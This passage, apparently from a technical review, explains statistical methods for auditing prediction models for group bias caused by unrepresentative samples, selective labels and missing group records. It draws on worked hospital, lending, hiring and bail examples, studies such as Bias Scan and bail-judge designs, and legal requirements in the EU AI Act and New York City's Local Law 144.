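The test can identify one cause, an uneven group share, and it assumes that the recorded members of each group are typical. To check that it ignores other faults, the researchers changed the source of the photographs for both young and old people, and the alarm rate was 8%. They did not test unusual selection in only one group, which could happen if ill members of B rarely reached the hospital. The test might then raise an alarm about B's share of the data even if that share were correct.

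Under-representation found by an audit is not necessarily the cause of a gap between groups. When 80% of the training patients were white, the full test flagged 38% of the warfarin models, although these models were slightly more accurate for Asian patients. Finding under-representation is still useful in a dispute with a developer who claims that one group is simply harder to predict, because it gives the developer a specific reason to re-examine the data collection.

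The auditor also needs a large set of labelled records from the reference distribution to train the shadow models. An auditor who has these records can use them to measure the model's errors directly.

### Comparing predictions with an unbiased sample

An auditor who has an unbiased sample can look for outcome-dependent sampling. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues study training data in which a subgroup's odds of a positive outcome are Δ times too high. A model that learns these data well will overstate that subgroup's odds by the same factor. To find the subgroup, they use Bias Scan, a program that searches combinations of features such as sex, race and age for the people whose predicted risks most exceed their actual outcomes.

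For each subgroup, Bias Scan asks how much better the outcomes would fit if the model's odds were multiplied by some factor q below one. If p is a person's predicted risk and y is 1 for a positive outcome and 0 for a negative one, the subgroup's score is the largest value, over all q, of

sum over its members of [y log q − log(1 − p + qp)].

Suppose 20% of a subgroup really have the outcome (odds of 1 to 4), but the training data doubled those odds, so the model predicts 33% for everyone. The best q is one half. If the test sample contains 100 members of the subgroup, 20 of them positive, the score is 4.4. With 1,000 members and the same share positive, it is 44.

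Since the program searches many subgroups, some will have high scores by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues derive a threshold that depends on M, the number of different combinations of features in the test data. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it is approximately

0.202M + 0.86√M.

With 100 combinations, the threshold is about 29. A subgroup with the doubled odds would need about 660 people to reach it, so the scan would miss a subgroup of 100 but catch one of 1,000. With enough training and test data, the scan will almost certainly detect any Δ above 1. The proof assumes that the model can learn the true pattern in the training data, that those data cover everyone in the test sample, and that nobody's risk is exactly 0% or 100%.

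The researchers tested this on ProPublica's data on reoffending. In the training data, they gave extra weight to reoffenders among women, or only among white women. When the model was a random forest, which can learn combinations of features, the scan found nearly the right subgroup once Δ was large enough. A logistic regression with separate terms for sex and race could not represent a bias specific to white women. It spread the effect over all women and all white people, and the overlap between the subgroup the scan found and the true one never rose much above 0.4 (1 is a perfect match). Adding a term for white women solved the problem. A model too simple to represent a bias can make that bias harder to detect in the data.

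The test data in this experiment were only comparatively unbiased. The 7,214 defendants in the file still included the extra reoffenders that Barenstein found, and the scan could not have detected them.

In a second experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues used 760,489 stops in which New York police suspected someone of carrying a weapon. They estimated each stop's chance of turning up a weapon and used those with at least a 10% chance as a less biased reference. These were 4.8% of the stops but accounted for 46% of the weapons found. The researchers trained a model on all the stops to predict whether the person stopped was Black, and compared its predictions with the reference. The scan picked out people under 70 stopped outside the Bronx, whose odds of being Black were 2.7 times as high in the full records as in the reference. The researchers acknowledge that the reference still depends on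 where officers chose to patrol.

An alarm from the scan means that the model's predictions do not fit the people in the test sample, but not necessarily that anyone sampled the training data badly. The researchers' definition of sampling bias also covers a model trained in one place or period and used in another, where people really do reoffend at a different rate. In World 2 of the hospital example, a version of the scan for understated risks could detect the model's error for group B on a representative sample of the region, but it would find nothing on records set aside from the hospital's own data.

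An audit's results also depend on the choice of scan. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) compares several scans in simulations. One checks whether people who receive the same yes-or-no recommendation have the outcome equally often. A subgroup's lower base rate affected this scan's results even when the researchers had added no bias. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects the outcome test for police searches. A scan that used the predicted probabilities instead remained accurate whatever the difference in base rates.

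### Measures that use only the dataset

Unbiased samples are often unavailable. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a *Data Bias Profile*, three measures that developers can calculate from the dataset alone.

- *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- *Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much better a model separates positives from negatives when they belong to the advantaged group.
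- *Proxy strength* is another name for subgroup separability, or how well the other features reveal a person's group.

The separation difference is the average of two differences in AUC. The first is between the AUC within the advantaged group and the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The second is between how often the model ranks a positive from the advantaged group above a negative from the disadvantaged group and how often it ranks a positive from the disadvantaged group above a negative from the advantaged group.

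When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into their datasets, each measure rose with the fault it was designed to detect and stayed fairly level for the other two. The exception was the reoffending data, where the separation difference barely rose as they made more labels wrong.

The profile cannot distinguish the two worlds of the hospital example. The representation difference is 0.78 in both. The separation difference is zero in both, because the quick test separates ill from healthy people equally well in the two groups. The separation difference is also zero if doctors missed most of B's ill people, a fault the measure should detect.

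It can also give a false alarm. Suppose every label is correct, but the disease looks different in B, so the quick test is positive for only 60% of B's ill members instead of 80%. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.80 in A and 0.70 in B, and the separation difference is 0.10. A developer who mistook this for label bias might pay experts to relabel records that have no errors.

The experiments did not reveal these problems because the researchers knew which fault they had added. An auditor sees only the final value, and the profile has no thresholds for deciding whether a value is too high. Ceccon and colleagues present it as a prototype for comparing datasets, and it had some success in that role. In the income data, the profile for married and unmarried people showed strong proxies, and deleting the feature most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the gaps. In employment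 data with weak proxies, deleting the strongest one changed little. The profile may therefore help an auditor predict which correction will change a gap, but it cannot establish whether the gap needs correcting.

### Searching for hidden subgroups

All these methods except Bias Scan start from groups the auditor has chosen. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) instead let a program find the groups. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart in 223,228 chest X-rays. A clustering program then sorted the images into 15 subgroups, using the model's predictions and a numerical summary of each image from a general-purpose vision model. The clustering program did not use the diagnoses or any information about the patients.

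The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered subgroups, and its true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98%. Its accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race and type of X-ray.

Some of this spread comes from the method. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it could group together images that the model tends to flag as positive. In the least accurate subgroup, the model flagged 98% of the ill patients and 98% of the healthy ones. This result is a useful warning about those images, but it does not mean that the patients have anything else in common.

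The researchers then looked for recorded characteristics that were unusually common in each subgroup. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices mattered more than age, sex or race. The model performed poorly on one subgroup that contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining it to do better on that subgroup raised its balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

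These findings suggest explanations that a comparison by sex or race would miss. For example, if men and women differ in how often they have tubes or drains in their chests, the equipment may explain a gap that appears to be due to sex. But Bissoto and colleagues found only associations, and they could check only recorded characteristics. Two subgroups with similar profiles differed by 24 points in true positive rate for no known reason. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the clusters would look the same whether a subgroup of frail patients photographed in bed reflected the hospital's real patients or an unusual selection of them.

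### Separating the number of raters from the model

Sometimes an auditor can remove one possible cause of a gap and see how much of the gap is left. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) studied 23 language models that rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. Its main question was whether a model asked to answer as a member of a demographic group would match that group's ratings. It first measured how closely each model matched each group's ratings when the prompt mentioned no group.

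One study compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points of the rating scale with the distribution of human ratings. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the model and the group of raters are at opposite ends of the scale. The models matched white raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 for *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, and 0.047 for *instruction-tuned* models, which have had further training to follow requests.

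The groups also differed in how many people had rated each text, and this affects the score. Suppose a group's opinions are spread evenly over the five points and a model correctly predicts 20% for each. If five members rate the text and each picks a different point, the model scores 1. If only one member rates it, all the human ratings are at a single point. The same model then scores between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the point, and 0.6 on average, even though the group's opinions haven't changed.

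To control for this, the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, recalculated every gap, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. Most of the base models' gaps disappeared and a few changed direction, so that result was mostly an artefact of the data. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but every one of these models still matched white raters better than Black raters, which the number of raters alone cannot explain.

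This control works because the researchers knew how many people had rated each text and could make the numbers equal. It does not correct for who those people were, so if the few Black raters had opinions that were unusual for their group, matching the numbers would not remove the resulting gap.

### How many people an audit needs

A small group also makes an audit imprecise. In the clinic example at the start, the model found 80% of the 200 ill majority patients and 60% of the 20 ill minority patients. The 20-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, so the counts are compatible with no gap or with a gap of more than 40 points.

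A true positive rate is calculated only from people who have the disease. Bissoto and colleagues had 1,164 test images from Black patients, but their estimate of that group's true positive rate had a margin of error of 6 percentage points, which implies that only about 250 of the images were of patients with the disease. For white patients, with 12,635 images, the margin was 2 points.

An auditor can calculate in advance how many people a test needs. Suppose group A is so large that its true positive rate of 80% is practically certain, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If B's true positive rate is t, the number of ill people needed from B is approximately

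(1.96 + 0.84)² × t(1 − t) ÷ d².

The table assumes that 10% of B's members are ill and that B supplies 5% of the test records.

| True positive rate in B | Gap | Ill people needed from B | All people needed from B | Total test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 47 | 470 | 9,400 |
| 70% | 10 points | 165 | 1,650 | 33,000 |
| 75% | 5 points | 588 | 5,880 | 117,600 |

If the developers set aside a tenth of their data for testing, detecting the 10-point gap requires a dataset of 330,000 people. Recruiting extra members of B for the test is usually cheaper.

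Checking many groups requires an even larger sample. If each of 15 independent comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and the auditor then needs about 300 ill people from B instead of 165 to detect the 10-point gap.

Researchers often leave out the smallest groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted subgroups with 15 or fewer members, and Occhipinti and colleagues dropped non-binary and Hispanic raters, among others, because there were too few of them. This avoids unreliable figures, but the audit then provides no information about those groups. Groups that remain can also be small. In one of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' collections, patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rate of any age group, but the researchers cautioned that only 37 test images from these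 patients had the "no finding" label.

### Missing group records

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one. Two of the three X-ray collections recorded only age and sex. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

An audit can misjudge the gap between groups when some records lack group membership. Suppose a model finds 80% of the ill patients in group A. Group B has 100 ill patients who visit the hospital regularly, of whom the model finds 80, and 100 who come only once, of whom it finds 40, so the true positive rate for group B is 60%. If clerks recorded group membership for 90 of the regular patients but only 10 of the others, the audit will find a rate of about 76% for group B, and the gap will appear to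 be 4 points when it is really 20. If clerks had left out group membership at random, the estimate would have been less precise but not systematically wrong.

Mistakes in recorded group membership usually hide part of a gap as well. If a fifth of the ill people recorded as members of B really belong to A, B's rate appears to be 64%. The same thing happens when an auditor guesses groups from people's names or postcodes, and the distortion can be worse if the wrong guesses are mostly about people for whom the model works unusually well or badly.

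### What the law asks of auditors

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for the data used to train and test "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. Because the requirements cover test data, a test set drawn at random from an unrepresentative collection does not meet them. But the Article sets no minimum sample and names no test, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that it does not define a practical method.

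As adopted in 2024, Article 10 also allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they had to delete the sensitive data afterwards. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in *The National Law Review* (July 2026).

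New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a much narrower check. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race.

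This ratio measures demographic parity among the people the tool assessed, so it excludes people who never applied. It does not depend on who could do the job, so it cannot separate a real difference in qualifications from a fault in the tool. The rules require employers to publish how many candidates the calculation left out because their group was unknown. They also let the auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as a group of 199 people in a pool of 10,000.

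## What outside evidence can separate the two explanations

An auditor cannot determine from the hospital's own records whether the disease is rarer in group B (World 1, where 20% of B are ill) or whether ill members of B are missing from the data (World 2, where 50% are ill). The auditor needs outside information, which could be a new sample of people or just a limit on how uneven the original sampling could have been. Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible answers, but the result is reliable only if those assumptions are true.

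### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

The hospital has records of 200 ill and 800 healthy people from B, but none for the other 19,000 members. Without further assumptions, the base rate in B could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the unrecorded members are ill, to 96%, if all of them are.

An auditor can narrow the range of possible population rates by setting bounds on the ratio of the sampling rate for ill people to that for healthy people. By the odds identity, the odds of illness in the population equal the odds in the dataset (200 ÷ 800 = 0.25) divided by this ratio. Dividing the population odds by one plus those odds gives the rate.

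| Limit on the sampling ratio | Lowest odds in the population | Highest odds in the population | Base rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Between ½ and 2 | 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.125 | 0.25 ÷ ½ = 0.5 | 11% to 33% |
| Between ¼ and 4 | 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625 | 0.25 ÷ ¼ = 1 | 6% to 50% |
| None | 200 ÷ 19,800 = 0.01 | 19,200 ÷ 800 = 24 | 1% to 96% |

*Sensitivity analysis* reverses the same calculation to find how uneven the sampling would have to be to change a conclusion. For example, group B's rate can match group A's 50% only if the sampling ratio was ¼, and a doctor who knows the region may be able to judge whether that is credible.

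The method also works for audit results. In the records, half of the people from group B who test positive are ill, so their odds of illness are 1. If the sampling ratio among them is between ½ and 2, group B's actual positive predictive value is between 33% and 67%. Group A's is 80%, so the gap is at least 13 and at most 47 percentage points.

This evidence requires almost no resources to gather, but it is only as good as the reasons for the limit. An auditor who is sure that the ratio is above ¼ can exclude World 2, but no limit of this form can exclude World 1, because every such limit allows for even sampling.

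### Models that lose however the gaps are filled

With selective labels, bounds can sometimes show that a model is worse than it needs to be, even if nobody can calculate its accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses such bounds to study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It compares models on three measures: the error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. A model is on the *frontier* if no alternative is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

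To test an existing model, the paper assumes that the model is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. Suppose the model flags 100 patients with the same features as ill. Doctors tested 80 of them and found 20 ill and 60 healthy. If the 20 untested patients are all ill, flagging everyone produces 60 errors and flagging no one produces 40. Flagging no one therefore avoids at least 20 errors, however many of the untested patients are ill. If doctors had tested only 50 patients and found 10 ill and 40 healthy, the same assumption would give 60 ill patients, and the model might be right to flag everyone.

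The paper proves that when a model fails this test, a single replacement model makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in positive predictions, whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof assumes nothing about how the selection worked, but it requires a yes-or-no outcome and some observed outcomes of both kinds for every combination of features. If outcomes are missing at random and everyone had some chance of being observed, analysts can locate the whole frontier exactly.

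The test needs no new data, but the paper does not yet apply it to a real case. The test is relevant to American employment law, under which a hiring procedure that disadvantages a group is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. An employer could no longer defend a model that fails the test by pointing to unobserved outcomes. The result would not show why the groups' recorded outcomes differ.

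### A random follow-up

The most direct way to separate the two worlds is to choose people at random from the whole of group B, including those the hospital has never seen, and examine them. If the true rate is p, the share of ill people among 100 has a *standard error*, or typical chance error, of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ 100),

which is 4 percentage points if p is 20% and 5 points if p is 50%. The follow-up would usually find between 12 and 28 ill people in World 1 and between 40 and 60 in World 2. So 100 examinations can settle a question that any number of additional hospital records would leave open. Smaller differences take more people. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of telling a rate of 28% from one of 20% needs about 210.

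Refusals bring the selection problem back. Suppose 30 of the 100 people refuse and 14 (20%) of the remaining 70 are ill. The rate among all 100 is 14% if none of the refusers is ill and 44% if they all are. After allowing for chance error, the auditor cannot quite exclude 50%. With only 10 refusals and 18 ill people among the other 90, the range would be 18% to 28%, and the auditor could exclude 50%.

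If half of the people refuse, World 2 can look exactly like World 1. For example, if 10 of 50 ill people and 40 of 50 healthy people agree to take part, the disease rate among participants is 20%. Inviting more people would reduce chance error but not this distortion. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend it on home visits and interpreters for 100 people than on letters to 1,000.

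A follow-up that finds a rate of 50% rules out World 1 but does not establish World 2, because the hospital may have seen a fair sample of B and failed to recognise most of the ill people in it. To check, the auditor can re-examine 100 of the 800 people whom the doctors recorded as healthy. None of them should be ill in World 2, but about 38 should be if the doctors missed 300 cases.

### Paying for the missing outcomes

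No examination can show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. The lender has to make the loan and wait. Suppose a model approves 400 of 1,000 applicants from group B, and 360 of them repay. Its true positive rate is

360 ÷ (360 + number of rejected applicants who would have repaid),

which could be anything from 38% to 100%. If the lender then approves a random 100 of the 600 rejected applicants and 40 repay, about 240 of the 600 would have done so, and the true positive rate is about 60%. The price of this knowledge is 60 defaults.

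Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, looked for the cheapest way to run such an audit for equalised odds. They assume the auditor pays a small fee to process each rejected applicant and a larger sum whenever one defaults. The obvious procedure is to lend to every rejected applicant until the auditor has seen enough repayments and defaults in each group. They instead consider only one group's members while estimating that group's rates, which roughly halved the cost in tests on income and law school data. They also prove that no method that works for every possible population can do much better. Detecting a gap half as large costs about four times as much.

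A second method needs fewer test loans but makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that the features of people who would repay follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and that the features of defaulters follow another curve of the same type. The approved applicants show part of each curve, and the program reconstructs the rest. It can then predict most outcomes from features, so the number of test loans stays small even when the auditor wants to detect a small gap. The two curves must be far enough apart for this to work. On the income data, the method reached the correct verdict every time, although Das and colleagues did not check that these conditions held.

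Both methods can rule out the lender's own past rejections as the cause of a gap, but they cannot correct for people who never applied. The tests also used datasets in which every outcome was already known, so nobody had to bear the losses. In practice, defaulting harms borrowers too, and no court would release defendants it considers dangerous to complete an audit.

### Matched applications

In a field experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for the applicant's group, then count the replies. The applicants are equally qualified, so a real difference in qualifications between the groups cannot explain a difference in replies.

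Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used such an experiment to check a common method for making hiring models fairer. In that experiment, Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the two older groups combined.

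Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers. They then compared false positive rates, the share of applicants without a callback whom the model would have called. They subtracted the rate for older applicants from the rate for young ones, so a positive number means the model favours the young. The method they tested randomly deletes older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate.

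The researchers also needed labels free of discrimination. They knew from the experiment that the callback rates should be equal, but not which decisions to change, so they estimated how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age. Starting with the decisions that age seemed to have influenced most, they took callbacks away from young applicants and gave callbacks to older ones until the rates matched. The table gives the results for a random forest.

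| Training data | Labels used in the test | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

Deletion seems to have overcorrected when the model is tested on the original labels, where it now favours older applicants, but on the repaired labels it still favours younger ones. The difference on repaired labels was larger for a neural network, at 0.095. The original labels are misleading because some older applicants were denied a callback solely for their age. When the model selects one of them, the test counts the selection as an undeserved advantage for the older group.

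Biased sampling made the disagreement worse. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, which was unrelated to age in the experiment. The researchers removed records until 90% of the young applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish. After equalising the callback rates, they measured a difference of −0.11 for the neural network on the original labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones.

The experiment's design gives strong evidence that employers discriminated. The exact size of the models' unfairness is less certain because it depends on which labels the researchers changed. Their stated aim was to select the older applicants whom age affected most, but the published procedure selects those whom age seemed to affect least. The models also ranked applicants only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of under 0.6.

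A matched experiment requires thousands of convincing applications and takes up employers' time without their consent. It can rule out a difference in qualifications as the reason for unequal callbacks, but it cannot measure the qualifications of real applicants, which may differ by age.

### Decision-makers assigned by chance

Matched applications are impossible in a courtroom, where a judge meets the defendant. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, instead used the fact that New York City assigns bail cases to judges nearly at random. Judges differ in how many people they release. If one judge released everyone, the share of that judge's defendants who later missed court or were arrested again would be the average risk for all defendants, because no outcomes would be missing.

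No judge is that lenient, so the researchers extrapolate from judges who release many people. Suppose the figures for one racial group are as follows.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% (no such judge) | 24% if the straight line continues |

The straight line is an assumption, but the most lenient judge's cases put bounds on the average risk without it. This judge released 90% of defendants, and 22% of those released committed misconduct, which is 0.9 × 22% = 19.8% of all the judge's cases. The outcomes of the other 10% are unknown, so the average risk lies between 19.8% and 29.8%. If a judge released 99%, the range would be only one percentage point wide.

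Once the average risk is known, researchers can compare defendants who would behave in the same way. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 20% of those released commit misconduct, then 16 of the released defendants commit misconduct and 64 do not. If the average risk is 24%, the judge releases 16 of the 24 who would commit misconduct (67%) and 64 of the 76 who would not (84%). Repeating the calculation for each racial group shows whether the judge treats equally risky people alike.

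In New York, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate of Arnold and colleagues, 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the other 2.6 reflected a difference in average risk. Both explanations were therefore partly right. In simulations, release quotas based on the corrected estimates nearly eliminated the unequal treatment, whereas quotas based on the raw gap could leave judges slightly harsher on white defendants.

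Arnold and colleagues used the same extrapolation in their audit of bail algorithms, where the problem of missing outcomes reduces to estimating four averages. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later used it to build new algorithms. These treated defendants with the same potential for misconduct equally across races and also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the outcomes that detention had hidden.

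This approach needs no new experiment, but it requires many decision-makers, many cases and an assignment process that nobody manipulates. It can rule out that a gap in decisions merely reflects a gap in risk, but it covers only people who reach a decision-maker and relies on their misconduct being recorded correctly. Arnold and colleagues note that the difference in average risk could itself result from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. Likewise, if the hospital assigned patients to doctors by rota, a doctor who tested nearly everyone would reveal the disease rate among patients who come to the hospital, but not among the missing people in World 2, who never come.

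### Weighting

An auditor who knows how likely each kind of person was to enter the data can undo the selection by weighting each record by the number of people it represents. At World 2's sampling rates, for example, each ill person from B would count as 50 people and each healthy person from B as 12.5. But a hospital rarely knows these rates.

A population register can take their place if selection depended only on something the register contains. Suppose 800 of B's records come from the city, where 120 people (15%) are ill, and 200 come from the countryside, where 80 (40%) are ill. If a register shows that half of B lives in the countryside, the weighted rate is

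0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 27.5%.

This would reduce the difference in base rates between A and B from 30 points to 22.5. If recorded and unrecorded people are ill equally often within the city and within the countryside, selection by place of residence accounts for only 7.5 points. But if ill people in both places avoid the hospital, as in World 2, the weighted figure is still too low. A disease register would be better evidence, provided its cases did not come from the same hospital.

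Pfohl and colleagues use weights for a different purpose, to find out which recorded difference between groups accounts for a gap in a model's performance. In the earlier example with three ages, the model was wrong about 24% of group A and 32% of group B, which had more middle-aged people. The auditor reweights everyone in the dataset to have B's mix of ages:

0.2 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 32%.

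This equals B's actual error rate, so age explains the whole gap. An auditor can also match the groups on the outcome or on the model's risk score. Matching on the outcome explains the gap if the groups differ only in their base rates and the model does not use group membership. Matching on the score tests whether the same score means the same risk in every group.

Such a weighted evaluation requires only computing time, but it can make a bad model look acceptable. A model that flagged the young and cleared the old would be wrong equally often in both groups at each age, so age would explain its gap too. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method does not separate a poor fit, perhaps from having too few records of a group, from a difference in the population. It cannot distinguish the hospital's two worlds either. If the auditor matches the groups on illness, the 30-point gap in positive predictive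 value disappears, which suggests that a difference in disease rates explains it. But the gap also disappears in World 2, where that difference exists only in the records.

### Biased labels and an unbiased sample without labels

Diagnoses are often expensive while features are cheap. An auditor could give the quick test to 400 randomly chosen members of B and diagnose nobody. If the test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, and π is the base rate, then

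share with a positive test = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π).

If 32% of people test positive, that implies a base rate of 20%, while 50% testing positive implies a base rate of 50%. The standard error is about 4 points, similar to that of 100 full examinations. But these estimates assume that the test is positive for 80% of people with the condition and 20% of those without it. Those rates come from the hospital's records and may not hold in the population. If the hospital chose whom to diagnose by test result, as in one of the earlier explanations, 50% testing positive would be compatible with a base rate of 28%. The quick test can exclude World 1 whether or not the hospital did this, but the auditor still has to choose between base rates of 28% and 50%.

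In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) make a more flexible assumption, which allows for several types of both ill and healthy people, such as mild and severe cases. They assume that each type has the same distribution of features in the dataset, in the population and in every group, but that its share may differ between them. Their method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each type and uses the unlabelled sample to estimate how common the types are in each group. It then gives more weight to the labelled records of types that the dataset underrepresents.

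In simulations with 25,000 records each, the usual estimates of the gaps between groups were wrong by 0.25 to 0.4 on average where selection was most severe. The corrected estimates were much closer to the true gaps, and their error grew only slightly as selection became stronger. These tests favoured the method, because the simulated data satisfied its assumption and the researchers gave the program the correct number of types.

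De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also applied it to MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. Their labelled variants came from ClinVar, a public archive drawn largely from patients. ClinVar often omits a patient's ancestry, which made an ordinary comparison between ancestry groups impossible. For the unlabelled sample, they took 851,704 variants that were each seen in only one ancestry group in gnomAD, a database of the general population. They compared Europeans (excluding Finns) with four other groups. The true positive rate differed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and the positive predictive value by at most 2.0. They concluded there was little evidence of unfairness.

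If the assumption holds, these figures rule out a large gap hidden by ClinVar's selection of patients. But no one has established which unlabelled variants cause disease, so the estimates have no independent check. The method can give more weight to a type of variant that is rare in ClinVar, but not to one that is absent. If clinics have rarely tested people of African ancestry, some of the harmful variants found mainly among them may be of a type missing from ClinVar.
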